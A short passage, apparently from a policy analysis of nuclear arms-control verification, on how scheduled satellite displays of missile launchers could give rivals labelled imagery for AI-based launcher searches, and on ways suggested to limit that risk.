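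Displays would also reveal information that stays useful longer than a launcher's position. Loss argued that AI searches for launchers are limited by a shortage of pictures of real ones, and regular displays would supply clear, correctly labelled overhead pictures. Countries could limit the damage by keeping their launchers' wartime disguises out of sight. Commercial satellites might also photograph the displays, so countries outside the agreement could learn from them too. Morić and Korda suggest keeping the times secret and the displays short. Even so, a display would be riskier for a small nuclear power than for a large one.
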